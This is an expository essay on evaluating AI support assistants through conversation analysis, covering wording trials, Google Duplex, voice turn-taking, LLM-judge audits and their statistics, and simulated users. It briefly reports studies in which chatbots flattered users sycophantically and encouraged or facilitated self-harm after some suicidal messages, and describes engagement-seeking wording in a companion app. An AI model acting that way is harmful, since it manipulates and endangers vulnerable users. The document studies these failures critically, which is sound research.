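The phrase "before you go" can keep a suicidal user talking for one more turn. It can also keep a bored user on an app that profits when she stays. Most people would approve of the first use and object to the second. Conversation analysts can describe how the phrase works in both conversations, but many doubt that their method gives them grounds for judging whether talk is good or bad.

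### Why analysts are reluctant to grade talk

The researchers who tried the holiday caller's opening line on chatbots argue that an analyst should describe how people make requests or clear up misunderstandings, not grade how well they do it. They compare a conversation to a pebble on a beach. A geologist can explain why the pebble is round or flat but doesn't call it good or bad.

The researchers apply this to some common complaints about language models. A technology founder had summarised a study of how models get lost over several turns, listing premature assumptions, full solutions offered too early and too many words. The researchers reply with two phone calls between people. In one, a salesperson cold-calling a business assumes too much too soon. The other, the start of a call to a window company, is wordy enough to cause confusion. These may be bad conversations, but the speakers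 take turns and repair misunderstandings like anyone else.

A reply isn't faulty simply because a person wouldn't have written it. Standards from communication training are also a poor guide, because trainers recommend "rapport" and "active listening" but seldom check recordings to see what people do when they achieve them. But a reply is still faulty if it doesn't help someone who asked for help. We can judge it by whether it serves its purpose without treating every difference from human practice as a fault. The researchers suggest that anything sold as conversational could be judged on basic features of interaction, such as turn-taking and repair.

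### Judging talk by its task

The same wording can be harmless in one service and dangerous in another. John Heritage found that health visitors filling in a standard form with new mothers tended to word their questions to invite a "no problem" answer. This is mostly polite, and a mother with a problem can still mention it. Clinicians who ask about suicide this way defeat the purpose of the question, which is to find the few patients who would answer yes.

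Elizabeth Stokoe's research on mediation shows how an analyst can use a service's task as a standard. Mediators help people in a dispute reach an agreement without going to court. In *Overcoming barriers to mediation in intake calls to services* (2013), Stokoe analysed about 200 first calls to British services from people who had fallen out with their neighbours. The services have to turn enough callers into clients to keep their funding, but mediators had no training in handling the calls.

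The callers rarely asked for mediation. *Narratives in the Wild* (Stokoe, 2026) reports that they often wanted the neighbour arrested, evicted or taken to court. One mediator explained that the service wouldn't take sides or try to decide who was right. The caller said nothing for 2.5 seconds, then doubted that her neighbour would cooperate. Impartiality is a principle of mediation, but it may not appeal to someone who is sure she is right.

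Another mediator described the steps instead: a letter to the neighbour, separate visits, and eventually a meeting. The caller said "yeh" or "yes" as she listened, but when the mediator asked whether this might be helpful, the caller hesitated and said she wasn't too sure. The mediator then said, "you'd be willin' t'see two of our mediators jus' t'talk about it all". The caller began to answer before the mediator had finished, starting with "Oh of course" and ending with "definitely".

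Stokoe explains the turnaround by noting that callers have usually described their neighbour as someone who would never cooperate, which implies that they themselves would. By agreeing that she is "willing", the caller can show this without the mediator taking her side. This is only one call, but Sikveland and Stokoe (2016), in *Dealing with resistance in initial intake and inquiry calls to mediation*, found the same pattern across a large collection. Callers agreed more strongly when mediators used "willing" in a question or proposal than when they used other wordings.

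Such recordings show how callers respond to each thing the mediator says, but calling them a "naturally occurring experiment", as Stokoe does, overstates what they can show. Nobody assigned the wordings at random, and mediators may have saved "willing" for callers who already seemed to be wavering. A caller who agrees on the phone may also miss the appointment, or attend without reaching a settlement.

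The service's task works as a standard only if the user shares its aim. A companion app's owner may see its task as keeping people chatting, and by that measure "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" was the best of the replies tested. Even when the user shares the aim, persuasive wording needs care. If an assistant tells a user, "You'd be willing to try a breathing exercise," she may agree because refusing would make her look difficult, and such agreement is not evidence that the exercise will help.

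### What the next turn can and cannot show

The 2.5-second silence and the "Oh of course" are both next-turn evidence. Such evidence has an advantage over intuition because it lets an analyst identify trouble without deciding in advance what a good explanation sounds like. Stokoe plays these calls in training workshops and stops the recording before the mediator says "willing". Across hundreds of workshops, mediators have rarely guessed what comes next, although they regularly hear it in their own work.

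A user's next turn is better at exposing trouble than at ruling it out. A correction such as "no, I meant my other daughter" clearly shows a misunderstanding, but a user who writes "thank you, that makes so much sense" may have received good advice or may just have had her suspicion confirmed that her sister is heartless. People also thank advisers who give them wrong information, because they asked about something they didn't know and can't tell that the answer is wrong. In such cases, researchers need evidence from outside the conversation.

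### Testing wording against outcomes

The trial of "something else" against "anything else" had evidence of this kind. In Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, 20 American family doctors first saw four patients each in their usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask after a patient had presented the main complaint, either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else". The study covered 224 patients.

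The patients had listed their concerns before the visit, so the researchers could count the ones that never came up. Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of these unmet concerns compared with the usual visits. The researchers detected no difference between asking about "anything else" and asking neither question. Visits with either wording were not longer than usual, which should reassure doctors who fear that a further question will make the visit run long.

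A later British study, *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018), makes the finding less certain. The researchers, who included Heritage, worked with 21 GPs and 320 patients. Some GPs asked about "any other concerns", some asked about "some other concerns", and others consulted as usual. Whether GPs said "any" or "some" made no apparent difference to how many concerns patients raised.

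However, there was little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising a concern they had planned to raise. In the consultations recorded without either question, about half of the patients brought up a further concern or a list unprompted. The GPs had volunteered and were interested in communication, and most patients reported high health literacy. The study was also meant to test whether a full trial was feasible, so the researchers reported only descriptive figures. The wording differed too, and "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" sounds slightly odd in English, unlike "Is there something else?"

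Leydon and colleagues suggest that the timing of a doctor's question may matter more than its wording. GPs left to themselves, if they asked at all, mostly asked late in the consultation, when there was little time to deal with the answer. Leydon and colleagues' results also make the trial weaker evidence for changing the wording of questions about suicide, although the case for avoiding "any" in those questions also rests on an analysis of what clinicians actually asked.

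Developers of AI assistants could run much larger trials at little cost by randomly varying one question across thousands of conversations. They would still need something like the list those patients wrote beforehand, because if "Is there something else on your mind?" gets longer replies, users may be raising neglected worries or may just be answering politely. Asking some users at the start what they hope to discuss would help show which.

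There is less outcome evidence from helplines themselves. In *Evaluating a training intervention for improving alignment between emergency medical telephone operators*, Gerwing, Steen-Hansen and colleagues (2021) studied a course at a Norwegian emergency medical centre that taught operators to acknowledge callers and show empathy while following a strict set of questions. An analyst compared 32 calls handled by the eight operators who took the course, without knowing which calls came before it. The operators' empathic remarks rose from an average of 1.5 per call to 2.8 after the course, and their acknowledgements from 0.1 to 1.6.

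Kindness could slow operators down, so Gerwing and colleagues measured how long operators took to log their first decision, such as sending an ambulance, in 3,034 calls.

| Average time to first decision | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Eight operators who took it | 169 seconds | 141 seconds |
| Eight operators who did not | 193 seconds | 178 seconds |

The trained operators' decision speed improved more than the others' did, which is encouraging for anyone who must locate a caller while listening to them. But the trained operators had scored highest in an interview about competence and motivation, so they might have improved more even without the course. The researchers measured how quickly the operators decided, not whether they decided correctly.

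### The Conversational Action Test

Trials take time, and many features of a conversation will never get one. Two of the researchers who made the pebble comparison have helped to devise a more direct way to evaluate a machine's talk. Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025), in *The conversational action test*, propose to judge particular actions, such as opening a call or correcting a misunderstanding, and not whether a machine is intelligent or could pass for human. Their test has seven steps:

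1. Choose a setting that conversation analysts have already studied.
2. Collect recordings of the machine, or person, under test.
3. Collect recordings of people doing the same things in a similar natural setting.
4. Transcribe and analyse both sets.
5. Pick practices to compare, and define each one with criteria an observer could check.
6. Ask whether the party under test uses the practices competently, and whether others treat it as a competent participant.
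7. Note any problems that designers could fix.

They tried this on Google Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. It launched in 2018 and has since been withdrawn. They compared five complete calls and several fragments that Google had published with people's calls to doctors, vets, universities and emergency services.

Duplex did well at the start of calls. It returned the greeting and stated its reason for calling, as human callers do. Sometimes it said "Hello?" after the restaurant had already answered. People do this too when they haven't heard properly, and it had the same effect when Duplex did it. The restaurant said hello again and the call restarted. Duplex also put "um" where human callers often put it, just before the reason for the call. Albert and colleagues found that many such sounds were placed too well to be explained only as a way to cover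 processing delays, which is how Google's developers had described them.

Duplex's repairs worked but were imprecise. In one call, it asked for a table on "Wednesday the seventh". The person at the restaurant asked, "For seven people?" Duplex answered that it was for four people, which corrected the number but didn't clear up the mishearing of the date as the party size. The person then had to ask when the booking was for.

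In a restaurant call, this leads to one extra question. In an AI support dialogue, it could matter more. Suppose an assistant repeats a label's instruction to take one tablet every eight hours, and the user asks, "Eight tablets?" Answering "No, one" corrects the number but leaves the user unsure what the eight referred to. "No, one tablet, then wait eight hours" corrects the number and explains the eight. Some imprecision isn't worth counting as a fault, though. When a restaurant asked Duplex "what day?", it gave the date as well as the day. Albert and colleagues list this as a lack of precision, but a busy receptionist might appreciate it.

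The test's main weakness for support is that a machine can keep a conversation moving without understanding it. Albert and colleagues mention Lenny, a bot that wastes telemarketers' time with 16 recorded lines in the voice of an elderly man. Lenny has no speech recognition. It waits for the caller to stop talking, then plays the next line, and sometimes asks whether the caller is still there. A smooth restaurant call ends with a reservation, but a support conversation can go just as smoothly without helping the user.

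The Duplex calls are also a favourable sample, because Google chose which to publish and had apparently edited them. Once Duplex began announcing itself as an automated service, some businesses reportedly ignored its calls as spam. As with messages of sympathy, people responded differently to the same words when they knew who was speaking. A fair test of a support assistant would need ordinary conversations, including failures, with users who know that it is an AI, and recordings of human text counselling for comparison.

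### What carries over from phone to text

Most of the human practices in these comparisons come from phone calls, and some findings depend more than others on people hearing each other. The difference between "something" and "anything" carries over to text, as does giving a reason with a refusal, but an officer's soft, stretched "Okay" doesn't, because "Okay" alone could look indifferent in a text reply.

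A practice may also carry over to web chat but work differently. The counsellor's "Mm hm" that Danby and colleagues studied may reach a young person after he has started typing about something else. Leaving it out also matters less, because he can write as much as he likes before pressing send.

The meaning of silence changes the most between phone and text. After 2.5 seconds of silence on the phone, the mediator had good reason to expect a refusal, but a counsellor can infer far less from a two-minute gap in a text chat. In focus groups, Kids Helpline's online counsellors said that the distance of text made young people feel safer, but that the lack of other cues made it harder to assess what was wrong.

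So a designer should ask what a practice did for the caller and look for a way to do the same in text. "Take your time" excused the distraught father from answering promptly. A user typing to an assistant doesn't have to answer promptly, so the phrase is usually unnecessary, but asking her one easy question instead of four would spare her effort in much the same way.

### Voice assistants and the meaning of a pause

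Spoken assistants bring timing back into the conversation, but their designers have sometimes misunderstood its purpose. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it cited a study of ten languages that had found similar gaps between speakers' turns. Federico Rossano, who co-wrote the study, objected that OpenAI had treated the average gap of about 250 milliseconds as "a benchmark to hit" rather than "a signal to interpret".

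An assistant can match the average human response time and still time its replies badly, because people find meaning in departures from the average. If a call-taker asks "Are you safe at home?", an immediate "yes" is more reassuring than one that comes after two seconds. But a friend who hears that someone has died may pause before speaking, and an assistant that always answers in a quarter of a second can sound as if the news made no impression.

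Many voice systems also misidentify the end of a user's turn. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied video of visitors talking to a museum robot in 2022 and of people using ChatGPT's advanced voice mode at home in 2025. They conclude from OpenAI's technical documentation and users' reports that the ChatGPT mode treated a silence as the end of a turn, as most widely used voice agents then did. Such a system may start replying when someone pauses to find a word. It may also stop talking when the listener says "uh huh", because it treats the sound as a new turn.

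Rudaz and colleagues found that people shaped their talk around the risk that anything they said might trigger a response from the machine. They also cite research in which a voice assistant frustrated people with dementia by interrupting them when they paused briefly in mid-sentence. A crying caller pauses in the same way, so such a system might have treated each silence between the distraught father's sobs as its turn to speak. Researchers had already built systems that predict the end of a turn from grammar and intonation as well as silence, so newer assistants may handle these pauses better.

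### When human judges disagree about good support

Even people trained in support don't agree on what it should look like. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) asked 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore to hold text conversations of about half an hour with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings.

The professionals consistently objected that the peer supporters missed signs of distress and gave advice too early. The peer supporters, however, said they had listened, affirmed the client, respected the client's independence and avoided giving advice. One chose not to follow up on a vague answer because he "didn't want to probe again". He saw this as respecting a boundary, but a clinician could see it as missing a sign of distress.

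Some of this disagreement comes from their different jobs. Clinicians learn to assess risk and steer a conversation, while peer supporters learn to keep someone company through a difficulty and draw on their own experience. Neither group is wrong about its own role, just as a Kids Helpline counsellor isn't wrong to hold back advice that an NSPCC officer would give. But the peer supporters could be mistaken about how much they advised, and an analyst could check this against the transcripts.

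The peer supporters also disagreed among themselves about the replies the system suggested. One participant thought some were better than what she would have typed, while others found the suggestions too much like a textbook. One worried that saying "I'm here for you, you are not alone" too early could make a client dependent on the supporter, though that sentence would probably earn full marks for empathy under many scoring guides.

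The client's reactions don't show who was right, because the client was a language model, and some peer supporters found it unusually cooperative. With a real client, researchers could at least see whether a gentle second question brought out something important or ended the conversation. Without that evidence, a developer who trains an assistant to satisfy the clinicians is choosing one profession's idea of support and should disclose that choice.

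### Sorting the differences

Three questions, taken in order, will sort most differences between an assistant and a call-taker:

1. What does the human practice do for the caller, and does this user need it? If she doesn't, the difference is harmless.
2. Does the assistant meet the need in another way? If it does, the difference is again harmless.
3. If the need goes unmet, do people's next turns or later outcomes show that they are worse off? If so, the difference is a fault. If nobody has checked, or the evidence conflicts, it is an unknown.

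For something an assistant adds, such as a fourth suggestion, the question is what it crowds out. Applied to some of the cases so far, the rule gives these results:

| What the assistant does | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never says "mm hm" in a text chat | Harmless | The user can finish her message before sending it |
| Apologises, then repeats the error | Fault | The user has to correct it again |
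| Sends a crisis number to someone already waiting for that service to reply | Fault | Her message shows that the referral hasn't worked |
| Speaks while the user is pausing in mid-sentence | Fault | The user has to stop and start again |
| Opens most replies with sympathy and validation | Unknown | Raters like single replies, but users may tire of the pattern |
| Asks about "anything else" instead of "something else" | Unknown | The two studies conflict, and both took place face to face |

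An AI system's behaviour can be a fault even when human call-takers do the same thing. The health visitors followed common human practice when they advised mothers before finding out whether there was a problem, but the mothers' guarded answers are still evidence against that practice. A difference from human practice can also be harmful even if nobody complains, since a dissatisfied user can close the app without saying anything.

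Most unknowns can wait for better evidence, but some need an answer now. For example, nobody needs a trial to decide that an assistant should give the emergency number first when a user has just hurt himself.

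## Auditing thousands of transcripts

An analyst can show from one conversation that an apology did not repair anything. A developer also needs to know whether this happens in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. Reading enough transcripts to find out would take years, so most audits use an LLM judge. People read a small sample to decide what to look for, and the judge checks the rest for it. This method turns talk into codes and counts, a practice conversation analysts have argued about for decades.

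### Should conversation analysts count?

Emanuel Schegloff set out the main objections in *Reflections on Quantification in the Study of Conversation* (1993). One example was laughs per minute as a measure of sociability. People laugh when something invites laughter, so a rate per minute doesn't distinguish people who had nothing to laugh at from people who heard a joke and stayed silent. A meaningful rate would divide the laughs by the number of places where a laugh was relevant. Schegloff didn't rule out counting, but he thought analysts had to understand single cases well first.

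Counting expressions of sympathy per conversation would have the same problem, since many users only want a train time or a recipe. The auditor should measure unrepaired trouble as the share of users' corrections that the assistant failed to act on. Otherwise, an assistant that rarely misunderstands users but never repairs its mistakes could look better at repair than it is.

Tanya Stivers, who led the ten-language study of the gaps between turns, argued in *Coding Social Interaction* (2015) that formal coding is compatible with conversation analysis when the codes come from earlier case-by-case analysis. Coding lets researchers test whether a practice is associated with something outside the talk, such as a speaker's age or a patient's treatment. In her subtitle, she asked whether this was "a heretical approach", which suggests that her colleagues were wary of it.

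Estimating how common a fault is requires counting, and the trial comparing "something else" with "anything else" would have had no result without it. But coding loses detail. The code "advice resisted" may cover both a caller who laughs and a caller who cries. Schegloff's objections are most useful here as guidance on how to count properly.

### From a practice to an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often an assistant gives advice too early. The work has seven steps.

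1. **Choose one practice that matters to users.** Heritage and Sefi's work on health visitors gives a reason to look at early advice, because mothers who hadn't asked for advice tended to receive it coolly.
2. **Define it by what a reader can see.** "The assistant rushed" invites argument. "The assistant recommended something before the user had asked for advice, and before it had checked what the problem was" can be settled from the transcript.
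3. **Code three turns together.** The user's message shows whether advice was due, the assistant's reply shows what it did, and the user's next message shows how she took it.
4. **Have people code a random sample.** At least two people should work separately, compare their answers, rewrite the unclear criteria and try again on fresh conversations.
5. **Test an LLM judge against them.** The test should use conversations that played no part in writing the judge's instructions.
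6. **Run the judge on the full set.**
7. **Read some of the conversations it flagged and some it didn't.** The first group contains its false alarms and the second contains its misses.

The third step makes this an audit in the spirit of conversation analysis. Albert and colleagues distinguish tests in which outsiders judge a conversation afterwards from repair, which they describe as a test participants carry out themselves. For example, a user who writes "no, that's not what I meant" has already assessed the reply.

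### One conversation, coded line by line

Coding needs definitions that fit on an index card. These three would do for a first attempt:

- **Early advice:** the assistant recommends a course of action before the user has asked for one, and before it has asked about the problem or had its understanding confirmed.
- **Unfitted empathy:** the assistant states a feeling that the user hasn't expressed, without marking it as a guess, or repeats one that the user has rejected.
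- **Unrepaired trouble:** the user corrects the assistant, and its next message doesn't act on the correction.

The table applies them to an invented conversation.

| Message | What happens in it | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man writes that his dad has moved in and he hasn't slept properly since. | Trouble described, no advice requested |
| 2 | The assistant tells him he must feel guilty for resenting his dad, and advises him to draw up a rota with his family. | Early advice, unfitted empathy |
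| 3 | He writes that he doesn't resent his dad and that there is no other family. | Feeling corrected, advice ruled out |
| 4 | The assistant apologises, tells him guilt is natural, and suggests that a brother or sister could take some nights. | Early advice, unfitted empathy, unrepaired trouble |
| 5 | He writes "ok thanks". | Unclear |

When the assistant first advises him, the man hasn't said why he isn't sleeping. His dad might wander at night, or he might have given up his own bed and moved to the sofa. His reply in message 3 shows that the advice was useless. If he had replied that his sister was free on Fridays, message 2 would still count as early advice, but the auditor should record that it worked. The auditor therefore needs separate codes for what the assistant did and how the user responded.

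Message 4 would look fairly good to a judge that read nothing else, since it contains an apology, some comfort and a practical idea. Only someone who has also read message 3 can see that it fails. Coders in a hurry could easily misread the last message. "Ok thanks" might mean that the user is satisfied, but he has just had the same bad suggestion twice and may have given up.

The assistant has two opportunities to give early advice, in messages 2 and 4, and does so both times. It has only one opportunity to leave trouble unrepaired, because the man corrects it only in message 3. That message contains two corrections, though, so the coders must decide beforehand whether to count them as one opportunity or two.

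### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people code the same 100 replies for early advice. Each flags 20, and 14 of these are the same. They also agree on the 74 replies that neither flagged, so they agree on 88% overall. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each flagged 20 replies at random would agree on about 68%. (They would both flag 4% and both pass 64%.)

Cohen's kappa, the statistic that appeared earlier in the comparison of GPT-3.5 with human supporters, measures agreement beyond chance:

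**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Here it is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. Perfect agreement is 1 on this scale and 100 on the one Shaikh and colleagues used. By convention, researchers call agreement of 0.6 or more substantial and 0.8 or more near perfect, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

When a code is rare, kappa can be low even if coders agree on almost every message. If two people each flag 10 messages out of 1,000 for suicidal thoughts, and five of those are the same, they agree on 99% of the messages. They would agree on 98% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.49. *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) describes this as a paradox and also reports Gwet's AC1, which rare codes affect less. For one code in the paper, kappa between LLMs and people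 was 0.26 and AC1 was 0.90.

The low figure was arguably more informative, since the LLMs had applied the code to 9% of messages and the people to 4%. In an audit of rare dangers, agreement about thousands of harmless messages can hide disagreement about the few dangerous ones, so it is better to report how many of those each coder caught.

A judge can also agree well with people and still be wrong. Baranski and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. A human coder is right 90% of the time, and an LLM that has learned to imitate that coder matches them 82% of the time. The LLM is then right only when both succeed or when its slip happens to undo the coder's mistake:

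0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.756

The LLM judge is right about 76% of the time. Baranski and colleagues therefore also test whether its codes lead to the same conclusions as the human ones. For example, an auditor might check whether users correct the assistant more often after replies coded as early advice, first with the human codes and then with the judge's.

### How well LLM judges match people

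Baranski and colleagues tried this on messages from three economics experiments, in which players bargained, made promises or led a team. They had students recode the messages and took a majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied conversations much closer to support. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, mostly in conversations with GPT-4o. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label the messages with 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious.

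In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, Ravi, David and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to find the moments in small-group discussions when a speaker tried to get others to respond or act.

| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between LLM and people |
|---|---|---|
| Baranski and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Moore and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.57 |
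| Ravi and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.64 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Baranski and colleagues measured human agreement between their students and the original papers' coders, who had different instructions, and Moore and colleagues used a version of kappa for several coders at once. But in the first two studies, the LLMs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

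**Weak codes.** These averages include some codes with very poor agreement. On whether a chatbot message misrepresented the chatbot's abilities, Moore and colleagues' LLM judge scored 0.08 against the human majority, and agreement among the people was only 0.45. Ravi and colleagues' coders reached 0.32 on whether a speaker was agreeing and 0.49 on whether one was building on another's idea, even after discussing their differences. Ravi and colleagues dropped both codes from the LLM test.

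Liu, Zambrano and colleagues found in *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4* that the codes people struggle with were also hard for a 2024 model. In support transcripts, "asked a question" will probably be easy to code and "showed affiliation" hard. If trained people can't agree on a code, an auditor has nothing to test the AI judge against and shouldn't publish a count for that code.

In Ravi and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 scored between 0.05 and 0.64 on the same task, depending on how the transcript was presented. It scored 0.05 when given a whole transcript, and 0.63 when the transcript also had thread links, which show which earlier remark each remark responds to. It did about as well when it saw only ten remarks at a time, scoring 0.60 without links and 0.64 with them. The difference between those last two scores is small compared with the variation between transcripts. Newer models may handle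 whole transcripts better, but using short windows is a simple precaution.

GPT-4.1 could also produce the links itself. It agreed closely with people on questions and their answers (kappa 0.90), but much less when speakers returned to their own point after an interruption (0.43). Users do this when they ignore early advice and carry on with their story, and a judge could easily mistake the next part of the story for a response to the advice.

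**Guidance.** Baranski and colleagues had a code for talk of a deal that left out a third player. Players wrote things like "50-50 me you?", which the students understood but the LLMs often didn't. When the researchers explained such shorthand in the instructions, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Adding examples that all the students had coded the same way didn't help.

People in distress also use shorthand, and Moore and colleagues warn that users may refer to suicide with many different euphemisms. Someone who has read the conversations has to teach them to the judge. The savings from LLM coding can pay for this work. In the economics study, LLM coding cost $185 and took 7.5 hours, while the students cost more than $1,000 and took 67 hours over five weeks.

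Two members of Moore's team read every message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide flags and 82 of the 133 violence flags. Their review removed the false alarms but couldn't recover messages the judge had missed. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the confirmed suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%, or roughly seven cases. The judge, rather than a person, coded most of the chatbots' replies.

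The inventory also shows why the choice of codes matters as much as agreement. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. One of their six codes for it was a reflective summary of what the user had said, which appeared in 36% of chatbot messages. Counsellors at Kids Helpline also summarise what children tell them, so that the children can correct them. Even if the judge identified the summaries accurately, a summary isn't sycophantic in itself, so the 70% figure probably includes some ordinary good practice.

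### Tracking emotion in crisis texts

Instead of coding particular practices, an auditor might measure whether people feel better. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, tracked emotion in 2,478 conversations about grief between volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text service, and people who identified as Black. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on their own computers.

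The model chose from 37 emotions and agreed with the human coders 37% of the time. When the labels were merged into positive, negative and neutral, it agreed 84% of the time, compared with 58% for random guessing. Many of its mistakes were between similar emotions, such as "hopeless" and "worthlessness", so it could follow broad trends better than particular feelings. Volunteers wrote only 19 of the 493 test messages, so the test provides little evidence that the study's results about volunteers' emotions are accurate.

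Some of the errors also affected texters who wrote in African American Language. One wrote of feeling alone and having to hide it from the children, with only a son who understood, and the model labelled the message "hopeful". Messages with many features of the dialect were uncommon in the collection, so such mistakes barely affect average accuracy. They could still lead an audit to overlook the users whose messages an assistant misinterprets most, so auditors should check a judge's accuracy separately for each group of users.

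Gong and colleagues also looked at three-message exchanges, in which a texter wrote, a volunteer replied and the texter wrote back. Distress tended to fall after volunteers gave information or suggestions and to rise slightly after they asked a question. The researchers sensibly don't conclude that questions are bad, because a question invites someone to say more about what hurts. An assistant trained to lower distress in the user's next message could learn to give advice early and ask no questions.

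### Correcting the count

Even a good judge gives a misleading total when the fault is uncommon. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 conversations for unrepaired trouble. In the human-coded sample, it caught 80% of the conversations that had the fault (its sensitivity) and passed 93% of those that didn't (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 7% of the sound conversations.

If the true share of faulty conversations is *t*, the flags must add up as follows:

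0.12 = 0.80 × *t* + 0.07 × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

*t* = (0.12 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.73, or about 6.8%

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fault | 548 | 137 | 685 |
| Does not | 652 | 8,663 | 9,315 |
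| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Only 548 of the 1,200 flags, about 46%, are correct. The judge is fairly accurate, but there are so many sound conversations that the 7% it wrongly flags outnumber the faulty ones it catches. If a company reported the 12% of conversations flagged as its failure rate, that figure would be nearly double the true rate, and the judge would still have missed 137 faulty conversations.

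The uncertainty in the corrected figure depends on how many conversations people coded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the range. If people had coded 100 faulty and 100 sound conversations, the 95% interval here would run from zero to about 12%. With 1,000 sound conversations instead of 100, it would narrow to between 4.5% and 9.2%. Coding more sound conversations is worth the effort because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

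No formula can correct the results of a judge that misses nearly every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about 20% of the defects in logs of AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge flagged 10% of conversations with no false alarms, the true rate of faulty conversations would be about 50%. The judge flagged none of the conversations in one set, but that result gave almost no information about how many were faulty.

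*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. For example, if they were 0.55 and 0.50, the denominator would be 0.05, and a one-percentage-point change in the flag rate would move the estimate by 20 points.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the sample and in the full set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation. It measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, then used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. Lee and colleagues' method still works if the fault is more common in one set than the other, but not if the judge reads adults' messages well and teenagers' slang badly, and the sample contained only adults.

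Comparisons between models need extra care because a judge may find one model's faults easier to spot than another's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports three differences between test conditions, of roughly 2, 7 and 17 percentage points. If the rate in each condition could be wrong by five points, only the largest difference is sure to be in the right direction. A company should have people code conversations from both its old and new assistants before announcing that the new one repairs more misunderstandings.

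### Why simulated users mislead

Simulated users are convenient because they need no consent form and can hold a thousand conversations overnight. Similarly, businesses have long used mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to test staff. *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?* (Stokoe et al., 2020) compared mystery shoppers' calls to British vets with calls from real clients and found that the two groups talked differently. This is to be expected, since real clients are calling about an animal they are worried about and mystery shoppers are not.

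Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well language models simulate users. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same AI agent, then scored how closely each simulator resembled the people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was scored against another. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users, and neither were models trained specifically to imitate them.

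The specific differences between simulated users and people matter more for an audit than the scores do. Simulated users gave all their information at the start, which leaves an assistant with little to ask and makes early advice look well informed. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back, so an audit for unrepaired trouble would find few corrections to count. They were also too cooperative and rated the agent more generously than people did, and the agent succeeded more often with them.

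The people in this study were themselves acting out written instructions rather than seeking help with real problems, so the gap between simulated and real users may well be wider than the study found.

Subtracting a few points from every result doesn't correct for simulated users either, because the error can go in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated shoppers also exposed different failures than real people did, and they least resembled speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *MirrorBench* (2026) adds that simulated users can be long-winded, slip out of their role or lose track of what they wanted.

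Crisis conversations are even harder to fake. Gong and colleagues had three leading models write some, and found that how the texter's distress changed during the conversation depended heavily on the method. When one model wrote both sides, the texter calmed down steadily in too many conversations. When two models talked to each other, 64% of conversations ended with the texter still highly distressed, partly because of the rule for ending the chat. The real conversations split almost evenly among five patterns, including early recovery, late recovery and no recovery.

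The simulated volunteers were also less specific. In one real conversation, the volunteer told a bereaved parent about an online community for people who had lost a child. A simulated volunteer offered the national crisis line and the emergency room, which would suit almost anyone.

Developers should still use simulated users to look for dangerous answers from a new model before a suicidal person encounters them. A scripted user can also repeat the same message after every update. These tests show what an assistant can do wrong, but estimating how often it happens requires real conversations.

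### Consent and access to logs

On the child protection line, officers interrupted callers who had just begun explaining their concern and asked them to consent to the research. An auditor of AI conversations usually reads them after they have ended. The user may have accepted the terms of service years ago, and the people she wrote about, such as her mother, boss or ex-husband, have not consented.

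Conversation analysts have also used recordings without explicit consent. Albert and colleagues had consent for their 500 recorded service calls, but they note that nobody explicitly consented to their use of Google's Duplex recordings. The same may be true of the field's classic recordings, which predate modern ethics review.

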